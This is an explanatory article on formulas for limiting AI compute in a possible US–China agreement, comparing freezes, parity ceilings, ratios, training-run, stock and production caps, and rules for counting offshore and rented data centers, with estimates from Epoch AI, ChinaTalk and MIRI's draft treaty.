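# Formulas for limiting AI compute between unequal states: freeze, parity ceiling, fixed ratio, headroom and capability threshold

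## AI compute and the gap between the United States and China

AI compute is the computing power that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it is in data centers full of specialized chips, and most of those chips are in the United States. China has the second-largest supply, but it is far smaller. If the two states agreed to limit AI compute, they would need a formula for turning their unequal holdings into a limit for each. They could freeze what each has, set one ceiling for both, fix a ratio between the two limits, or limit what AI systems can do instead of limiting the hardware.

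No agreement in force between the United States and China caps AI compute. The two governments opened a dialogue on AI in September 2026.

### Why limits usually fall on compute

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Compute is the input that governments can most readily control, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can easily share it, but a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep others from using. Officials can also count chips and check the count. Large training efforts are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity.

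Few firms can make AI chips, and a handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication, and the lithography machines that print the circuits. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC supplies both the advanced wafers and the advanced packaging for the leading AI chips. A government that wants to count the chips can therefore start from a short list of factories.

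Outsiders can learn a lot about a data center without entering it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in a directory of data centers, estimates that a Huawei facility in Inner Mongolia has a computing load of 170 megawatts and a capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The researchers combined satellite images, company disclosures and a model that infers the facility's power from its cooling equipment. The capacity figure depends on which chips are inside, which they also had to estimate.

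Limits on compute are useful only if dangerous or strategically important systems need a lot of it. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, do need a lot, because their performance improves predictably as developers use more compute for training. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialized systems achieve impressive results with far less, and they name military uses as a case that compute rules may miss. They also say that better algorithms and hardware gradually weaken such rules.

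### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers measure the size of a computation in FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP/s, or operations per second. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second when it stores each number in 16 bits, and about twice as many at 8 bits. A developer that runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed performs roughly 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

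Training is how a model learns from data. Inference is the use of the trained model, often in many copies at once, to answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers can use much of the same hardware for both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and R&D, which includes training. A limit on a state's total hardware would therefore restrict its AI services as well as its research.

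Chips differ greatly in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of Nvidia's H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5 H100s. Huawei's Ascend 910C works out at a little over three quarters of an H100, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls, at about 0.15.

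The H100-equivalent ignores memory and the links between chips, a serious defect because inference depends heavily on both. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 scores low on this measure but is arguably better than the H100 at inference. The unit may instead overstate Chinese-made chips, since the rated speed of Huawei's hardware may not match its real performance, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions. Growth rates also depend on the measure used. World capacity for agentic inference, in which AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its hardware research. Negotiators who wrote a cap in H100-equivalents would have to bargain over how to convert each chip as well as over the size of the cap.

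### How much each country has

Epoch AI bases its world total for AI compute on the sales of five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. When Epoch published the database in January 2026, the total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Analysts writing a few months later used an Epoch figure of 20 million.

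The newest national breakdown dates from October 2026. Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to calculate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That result, listed in Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, implies a ratio of about 7 to 1. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, gives the yearly figures. The American share of new compute was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power.

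Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, give a higher estimate, likely between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. They want Washington to manage chip exports so that the American lead stays near 8 or 9 to 1. They acknowledge that the ratio is hard to establish, since it depends on estimates of China's installed chips, its factories' output, legal imports, smuggling, and how long chips last. On output alone, the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000.

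The highest ratio comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, reports the finding from a South China Morning Post story. The same study also gives a high estimate of the total compute China can access, 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The ratio cannot apply to that total, because 16 times 4.6 million is about 74 million, well above even the 52 million that a world total of 20 million would reach after a year of 2.6-fold growth. It is best read as covering training alone.

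For China by itself, ChinaTalk has published the most detailed count, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
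| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first row is fairly reliable because it is based on company filings and published sales data. The rows for smuggling and remote access come from simulations. The analyst assigned a plausible range to each unknown, drew values at random 200,000 times and tallied the results. New information can easily change these estimates. For example, the median for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke that Supermicro executives had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

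ChinaTalk also published a second analyst's estimate of demand, which added up what Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models and came to about 2.8 million as well. The match is encouraging but weak evidence. The analyst based the estimate for business customers, the largest category of inference, mainly on OpenAI's disclosures about its own clients, and ChinaTalk claims confidence in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

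Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) examines smuggling separately and more carefully. It makes two estimates: one from indictments and reports of chips that went missing outside China, and one from the number and size of dealers inside it. Combined, they give 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The paper puts its median at about a third of China's total, which implies a total near 2 million, excluding compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Without its last row, the ChinaTalk table comes to 1.8 million, so the two counts agree fairly well on what is physically in China.

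Chinese figures use a different unit, the exaflop, which here means 10^18 operations per second. China's AI computing power reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a report from a computing conference in Hunan by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The report does not give the numerical precision, so the total could be about 2.6 million H100-equivalents if divided by the H100's 16-bit speed, or 1.3 million if divided by its 8-bit speed. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own data on Chinese systems as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

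None of these estimates settles which country a chip's compute should count toward. Epoch AI's October shares show where chips ended up, and its ownership database tracks who owns them but not who uses them. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, but they do not publish how much of it Chinese customers rent. The ratio of those 16 million to the 1.8 million inside China is about 9 to 1. If the 1 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are accessed remotely moved from the American column to the Chinese one, the ratio would fall to a little over 5 to 1. This calculation is rough because some of the remote compute never belonged to American firms. Still, the rule for deciding whose limit a data center counts against can matter as much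 as the quality of the count.

National totals also overstate how much compute either country uses for its most advanced models. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

The evidence leans towards a widening gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. From Broadcom's sales data, Epoch AI estimates that the company shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, the type of processor Google uses, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI compute inside China. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas four American companies had plans in April 2026 to spend $650 billion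 within the year. However, the Chinese figures grew by 146%, or about 2.5-fold, which is nearly as fast as the world's 2.6-fold growth, and rented capacity abroad could add to that.

### The rules in notation

Because the real numbers are so uncertain, this section compares the formulas using invented ones. The leader is the state with more AI compute at the time of the agreement, and the laggard is the state with less. The leader holds 10 million H100-equivalents and the laggard 1 million, and without a deal each doubles its holding every year. These figures are not estimates of American and Chinese compute. The true American stock is larger than the leader's, and world compute has lately grown faster than this. Even the laggard is well equipped, since Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with 1 million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's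 leading model of 2023.

After three years without a deal, the leader has 80 million and the laggard 8 million. The ratio is still 10 to 1, but the difference has grown from 9 million to 72 million.

L and F are the amounts of compute the leader and the laggard hold on the baseline date, and CL and CF are their caps. Headroom, HL or HF, is a state's cap minus its holding, which is the amount it may still build. The last column applies each rule to the illustrative pair.

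| Rule | In one sentence | Notation | Example, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Each state may keep what it held on the baseline date and add nothing. | CL = L, CF = F | 10 and 1 |
| Parity ceiling | Both states have the same limit, whatever each holds. | CL = CF = C | 10 and 10, if C = 10 |
| Headroom | A state may build a set amount beyond what it holds. | CL = L + HL, CF = F + HF | 10 and 10, if HL = 0 and HF = 9 |
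| Fixed ratio | The two limits stay in a set proportion. | CL / CF = r | 10 and 6, if r = 5/3 and CL = 10 |
| Capability threshold | No AI system may score above an agreed level on agreed tests. | K ≤ K* for every system; no CL or CF | no limit on hardware |

K is a system's measured capability, and K* is the maximum the agreement allows. A parity ceiling above the lagging state's compute automatically gives that state headroom, so the second and third rows can describe the same deal, as they do here.

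The freeze and the headroom rule take L and F as inputs, so an error in the estimate of China's holding leads to an error in China's cap. ChinaTalk estimates that holding at 1.8 to 4.8 million. Under the other formulas, negotiators can write down the limits without first agreeing on how much each state holds, though inspectors would still have to count chips to enforce a parity ceiling or a ratio. In the illustration L and F are stocks of hardware, but they could also stand for the chips a state receives in a year or the size of its largest training run.

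## Capping training runs, national stocks or chip production

An agreement can cap the compute used to train any single AI model, the total compute a state holds, or the number of chips it makes or receives in a year. Which of these it caps can matter more than the formula. If one state has ten times as much hardware as another, an equal limit on training runs leaves that gap unchanged, while an equal limit on new chips closes it only once the old chips have worn out.

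### Training-run caps

The most detailed proposal for limiting training runs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, because developers could otherwise keep improving the large models they already have. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement, and the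 drafters call their numbers best guesses.

They cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests. A training-run cap similarly limits the size of each run but not the number of runs.

Governments would report each run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. They would give the coalition's technical body an estimate of the total FLOP and access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. A developer could not make a run look smaller by using less precise numbers, because the draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

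To prevent hidden training runs, the draft requires any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these numbers. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, so MIRI wants a limit well below what frontier developers already use. It concedes that even 10^24 FLOP, roughly a million dollars' worth of training, would be a gamble. It also worries that current models are close to some dangerous capabilities, since AI companies can no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.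 The agreement would take a year or two to come into force, and by then better methods would get more out of the same compute. The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

A higher cap would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would notice 100,000 chips on a run of 10^26 FLOP much more easily than 1,000 chips on a run of 10^24. MIRI gives this advantage little weight, though it admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 H100s. Its reasoning is a good case for caution, but it does not show why the cap should be 10^24 FLOP rather than ten times higher or lower.

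Anthony Aguirre proposes a limit a thousand times higher in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a book-length essay from the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on AI risk. He would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and would also limit how fast a finished system may run, to 10^20 FLOP/s. Andrea Miotti and colleagues chose the same training limit in *A Narrow Path* (2025), with a speed limit ten times lower. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the thresholds in these proposals:

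| Threshold | MIRI draft | Aguirre | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban on post-training above | 10^23 FLOP | none | none |
| Ban on processing speed above | none | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Monitoring or licensing of training above | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Monitoring or licensing of post-training | no separate threshold | none | license for changes that increase capability |
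| Monitoring or licensing of processing speed above | 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |

Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s to about 10,000. Hardware running at Aguirre's limit would perform 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. At Miotti's limit it would need more than three years, so if that limit also covers training, it would have much of the effect of a lower training cap.

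A lower cap also requires inspectors to find smaller secret projects. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, though this figure comes from a single analysis. A hidden site of that size, running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^27 in eight years. MIRI's lower limit is safer if dangerous systems turn out to need little compute, but it depends on finding sites that satellites may well miss. Even the higher limit is not secure against a determined state, because Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100s, and a site that large would reach 10^27 FLOP in under ten months.

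Inspectors would also have to tell training from inference, since both can run on the same chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. That result holds for cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work. Chips that meter their own operations would provide better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to get enough of them into use.

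Existing law uses training compute to trigger oversight rather than to limit training. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP takes on extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have crossed this threshold by the end of 2028. Developers report their own compute figures, and according to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check them. The Institute for Law & AI defends the EU's approach in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, arguing that a threshold should be a filter that triggers scrutiny. The treaty proposed in *New AI safety treaty paper out* also works this way, with audits above the threshold and a power to pause development if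 the risks are unacceptable.

A threshold that only selects models for review can work even if it is badly placed, because regulators examine each model before deciding anything. Between rival states, relying on this review is a weakness, because each government would have to trust the other's judgment of its own companies. Aguirre wants hard limits, as unambiguous as possible, so that others can verify and enforce them.

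### What an equal training limit leaves unequal

A training-run cap sets the same limit for both states. MIRI's cap would immediately prevent developers in both countries from doing training runs as large as some they have already completed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

The leader would still have far more hardware. In the invented example, the leader holds 10 million H100-equivalents and the laggard 1 million. If each used all its hardware for training, at 40% of rated speed, the leader could complete about 126 runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year and the laggard about 13. If they used it for inference instead, the leader could run ten times as many copies of a model of the same size as the laggard could. Aguirre's speed limit does not change this, because it applies to each AI system separately. The leader could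 run 100 systems at the maximum speed, while the laggard could run 10.

The counting rules can add to the leader's advantage. Those in the *Appendixes* to Aguirre's Keep the Future Human are mostly strict. They count the compute used to prepare a model's data and, if the model was trained on a larger model's output, the compute used to train the larger model. But they exclude trial models that people examine and discard. A leader could therefore try ten designs for every one the laggard tries and keep the best, with both staying within the limit.

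MIRI's draft also lets people continue using models trained before the agreement, so the state with the better models at that point keeps them. But that state can no longer use extra hardware to train larger models, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American technological lead.

An equal limit is still the natural formula for training runs. A freeze would hold each state to its own largest past run, so the state that was behind would have to accept smaller models for as long as the agreement lasted. Under a 5 to 3 ratio, inspectors would have to approve a model in one country and ban an identical one in the other. That makes little sense if the aim is to prevent dangerous systems, because the model would be equally dangerous in either country.

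### Stock caps and the choice of unit

A stock cap limits all the hardware that counts as a state's, so it restricts inference as well as training. MIRI's draft doesn't cap national stocks, but its reporting rules would produce a national count. Within 120 days, each government would register every cluster above the 16-H100 limit, with the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until the coalition had certified their destruction, so a state couldn't report chips as scrap and keep using them.

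A stock cap does not limit how a state uses its hardware. The laggard could put all of its one million H100-equivalents into a single training run, which would reach 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of rated speed. The leader could reach 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP in the same way. Both runs would be large enough to fall under the ban that Aguirre and Miotti propose.

Negotiators could write the cap in chips, H100-equivalents or megawatts, and the size of the gap depends on the unit. Suppose the leader's 10 million H100-equivalents are all Nvidia B200s, each equal to 2.5 H100s. The leader then has 4 million chips. If half of the laggard's 1 million H100-equivalents are in H20s, at 0.15 each, and half in Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, at about 0.77 each, the laggard also has about 4 million chips.

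For megawatts, a separate calculation can use the figures for real facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger imply about 2.1 kilowatts. If the leader's hardware matches the first figure and the laggard's the second, the three units give these results:

| Unit of the cap | Leader | Laggard | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
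| H100-equivalents | 10 million | 1 million | 10 to 1 |
| Megawatts | 10,000 | 2,100 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Chips | 4 million | 4 million | 1 to 1 |

Counting chips is the worst choice because it makes very unequal holdings look equal and rewards a state for replacing less powerful chips with more powerful ones. A state that swapped every H100 for a B200 would have two and a half times the compute with the same number of chips.

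Megawatts are easier to check from outside, but power use alone cannot distinguish AI from climate simulation or financial modeling, as Ansari points out, and no published study has measured how often monitoring power would raise false alarms. A cap in megawatts also favors the state with the more efficient chips, which in practice is the leader. In the example, equal ceilings in megawatts would leave the leader with about twice as much compute, and a 5 to 3 ratio in megawatts would become 3.5 to 1 in H100-equivalents.

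H100-equivalents come closest to measuring what the parties care about, and a careful definition can fix some of the unit's defects. Scher and colleagues define it by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 therefore scores the same at 8 bits as at 16, which avoids the doubt over precision in China's exaflop totals. The measure still ignores memory, so the draft also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), however slow its chips are. A national cap would need a similar test, or states could build up hardware that scores low but is excellent for inference.

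Errors in the count matter more for the smaller stock. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of the 20 million units in Epoch AI's world total would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. They call these units chips, but the total matches Epoch's figure in H100-equivalents. In the example, a million units would be a tenth of the leader's holding but would double the laggard's.

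A stock cap works with a freeze, an equal ceiling or a ratio, because each sets a total for each party. The parties must first agree on a unit for any of the three. A freeze measured in chips would allow different upgrades from one measured in megawatts, and a ratio that looks generous in one unit can be harsh in another.

### Production caps and the lifetime of chips

A production cap limits how many new chips a state makes or receives in a year. Inspectors would start with the few companies that AI chip production depends on, including TSMC, ASML (the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines) and the three producers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Under MIRI's draft, monitors would follow each chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared data center, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

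The production limit is optional in the draft. A council whose first members are the United States and China could set one by consensus, at a level that lets states replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The limit is meant to prevent a stockpile that would let a state build superintelligence quickly after leaving the agreement.

If both states may receive the same number of new chips each year, their purchases no longer widen the gap between them, but the leader still has the chips it bought before. The gap shrinks only as those older chips wear out.

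Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years and each state may receive 1 million H100-equivalents a year. Both states doubled their holdings every year before the agreement, so a little over half of each stock is less than a year old when the cap begins. The two stocks then develop as follows, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Years under the cap | Leader | Laggard | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
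| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 1 to 1 |

(Each figure is rounded separately.)

The ratio falls quickly because the laggard is adding to a small stock, but the absolute difference hardly changes at first. After three years the leader is still 7 million ahead. Most of that advantage disappears in the last two years, when the many chips bought just before the agreement reach the end of their lives. Rapid growth before a deal therefore protects the leader's advantage for most of a chip's lifetime, but the advantage then falls suddenly.

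In the long run, a state's stock equals its yearly allowance multiplied by the lifetime of its chips, which Scher and colleagues put at "typically only a few years". To maintain a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, the leader needs 2 million a year if chips last five years and 3.3 million if they last three. An equal production cap therefore becomes a parity ceiling after one chip lifetime, and the level of that ceiling depends on how long chips last, which neither side fully controls.

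That figure comes from a period when owners could buy as many replacements as they could afford. A cap would make old chips more valuable, giving owners who would have replaced them with better ones a reason to keep them running. The leader has more old chips and gains more from keeping them, so the gap would probably last longer than past replacement habits suggest.

A ratio is easy to apply to production. If the leader receives 2 million chips a year and the laggard 200,000, their stocks stay at 10 to 1 indefinitely. A ban on all new chips also keeps the ratio at 10 to 1, until both stocks reach zero in the fifth year. A freeze on production is much looser than it sounds. If each state may keep receiving as many chips as it did in the year before the agreement, about 5.2 million and 520,000, their stocks grow to 26 million and 2.6 million within five years.

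The laggard would also care who may build chip factories. Under MIRI's draft, sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, but sales of chipmaking equipment would require consensus between the United States and China. The United States could therefore let China buy chips but deny it the machines to make its own. Scher and colleagues defend the distinction by arguing that a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. An allowance of chips would be worth less to China if it had to buy them from its rival's suppliers than if it could make them itself.

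### Where the effort goes

States and companies put more effort into whatever an agreement leaves uncapped, as the naval powers did with cruisers after they limited battleships in 1922. American export controls on AI chips have already had this effect. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, explains that officials wrote the controls when inference was a small part of frontier development, and left the H20 mostly exempt. Developers have since begun to use inference chips like the H20 to help build frontier models, by generating synthetic training data and carrying out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

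The same could happen under a training-run cap. Scher and colleagues define training as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. Their FLOP count appears to leave out the compute that another model uses to write training data, although inspectors would see the data. Aguirre's rules count that compute. Both proposals let a developer give a finished model more computing time for each problem, although Aguirre limits the speed. The state with more hardware can generate more training data and run finished models for longer, so a training-run cap on its own pushes competition towards uses of compute where the leader has an advantage.

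Caps on national stocks or chip production push states towards better methods, because a state that cannot add chips can still look for algorithms that need fewer of them. The lagging state may be as good at this as the leader. Because better algorithms can make up for missing chips, MIRI's draft would also restrict research into them, which is a far more intrusive rule than counting chips.

Hardware that builds up under a training-run cap also makes the cap easier to break. Suppose both states obey a limit of 10^27 FLOP and continue to double their stocks. If each could put all its chips into one run, the leader would initially need about three days to reach the limit and the laggard about a month. Three years later, the leader would need less than nine hours and the laggard less than four days. No real developer could coordinate that many chips so well, but the time available to detect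 a violation and respond would still shrink every year. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a cap on chip production.

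## Counting offshore data centers and allied compute

A cap on a state's stock of AI chips, or on the new chips it receives, needs an attribution rule to determine which state's limit a data center counts against. A data center in Virginia that an American company owns and uses clearly counts against the American limit. But one in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents could count against the limit of Malaysia, the United States or China.

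Negotiators could attribute compute by territory, by owner or by user. They could also count by bloc, adding the compute of each side's allies to its own. Suppose the leader has 8 million H100-equivalents at home, and its companies own another 2 million abroad, of which the laggard's firms rent 0.5 million. The laggard has 1 million at home. The leader's allies own 1 million, all outside both countries. The four rules then give these totals, in millions:

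| Attribution rule | Leader | Laggard | Ratio | Counts toward neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8 to 1 | 3.0 |
| Owner | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10 to 1 | 1.0 |
| User | 9.5 | 1.5 | 6.3 to 1 | 1.0 |
| Bloc (owner, with allies) | 11.0 | 1.0 | 11 to 1 | 0.0 |

The counting rule a state prefers depends on the formula. Under an equal ceiling, each state wants a low count for itself. If the ceiling is 10 million, the territory rule lets the leader add 2 million at home and any amount abroad, while the owner rule lets it add nothing. The bloc rule would force the leader or its allies to give up 1 million. Under a freeze, each state wants a high count, because whatever it holds on the baseline date becomes its cap. The laggard would therefore want its rented machines to count under a freeze, which would raise its cap from 1 million to 1.5 million, but not under a ceiling.

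### What each rule requires and rewards

Counting by territory needs the least evidence. Each government registers the data centers on its own soil, which it can legally inspect, and the other side checks the register against satellite images and site visits. Trade statistics are a poor substitute; Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with large-scale smuggling.

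Under an equal ceiling, the territory rule favors the state whose companies own more compute abroad, and it gives both states a reason to build there. Suppose the agreement instead freezes domestic compute at 8 million and 1 million, and the leader's companies start with 2 million abroad and double it every year. After three years they own 16 million abroad and 24 million in total, but the official ratio is still 8 to 1.

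The owner rule closes that gap. Inspectors would need purchase contracts and company records that trace each data center to its ultimate parent. The rule would also cover Chinese capacity abroad, such as the six data centers that Alibaba Cloud has in Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Under an equal ceiling, the rule favors the laggard, whose firms could rent as much compute as they liked from the leader's firms while it counted against the leader's allowance. Companies would have a reason to transfer ownership of data centers instead of moving the chips. If the leader's firms sold their 2 million offshore H100-equivalents to a foreign investment fund and leased them back, the leader's count would fall to 8 million, but its firms could keep using the same machines.

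Counting by user comes closest to what the parties care about, but it needs the most evidence. Cloud providers would have to disclose who rents their machines and on whose behalf. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) sets out the questions a provider faces under a similar American rule, including who ultimately benefits from the work and whether an intermediary is renting for someone else. Because rentals can start and end within a day, the parties would also have to agree whether to count average use, peak use or reserved capacity.

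Finished models may carry traces of the type of chip used to develop them, but inspectors could not use those traces to count the chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories bear traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those laboratories could only have rented or smuggled such chips.

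Under an equal ceiling, the user rule favors the leader because rented machines count against the laggard's allowance. The rule also gives the laggard's firms a reason to rent through intermediaries or to replace rented machines with their own.

Negotiators could combine a bloc count with any of the other rules. Counting by user with allies included, for example, gives 10.5 million to 1.5 million, or 7 to 1. A bloc count requires registers from states that may not have signed the agreement, and it favors the side whose allies have less compute, in practice China. It also rewards the leading state for placing data centers in friendly states that are not formally allies. Some American strategists already think in blocs. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), for example, treats democracies as a group with a narrow window to pull ahead.

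### Rented chips in Southeast Asia

American export controls show how companies respond when a rule covers buying chips but not renting them. From October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. Demand then fell in China and rose in neighboring countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

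The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of the year, with roughly three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia. According to ServerNews, the institute forecast that rented compute would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk put the share at about a fifth in November, down from more than a third in its April estimate, but it had built a new model between the two, so the lower figure does not mean that Chinese firms were renting less. Rented chips make up a larger share of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk estimates that share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100s.

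These forecasts predate a major change in American policy. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, introduced a rule that counts rented compute by user. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center that provides significant compute to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers must obtain permission by 17 February 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

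"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. A data center just below that size, running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 38 days. The threshold is therefore too high to enforce a strict cap on training runs, but it would work well for counting a national total. To keep 0.5 million H100-equivalents off the count, the laggard's firms would have to spread them over more than 650 sites. BIS adds linked data centers together, so the sites could not pool their capacity without being counted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

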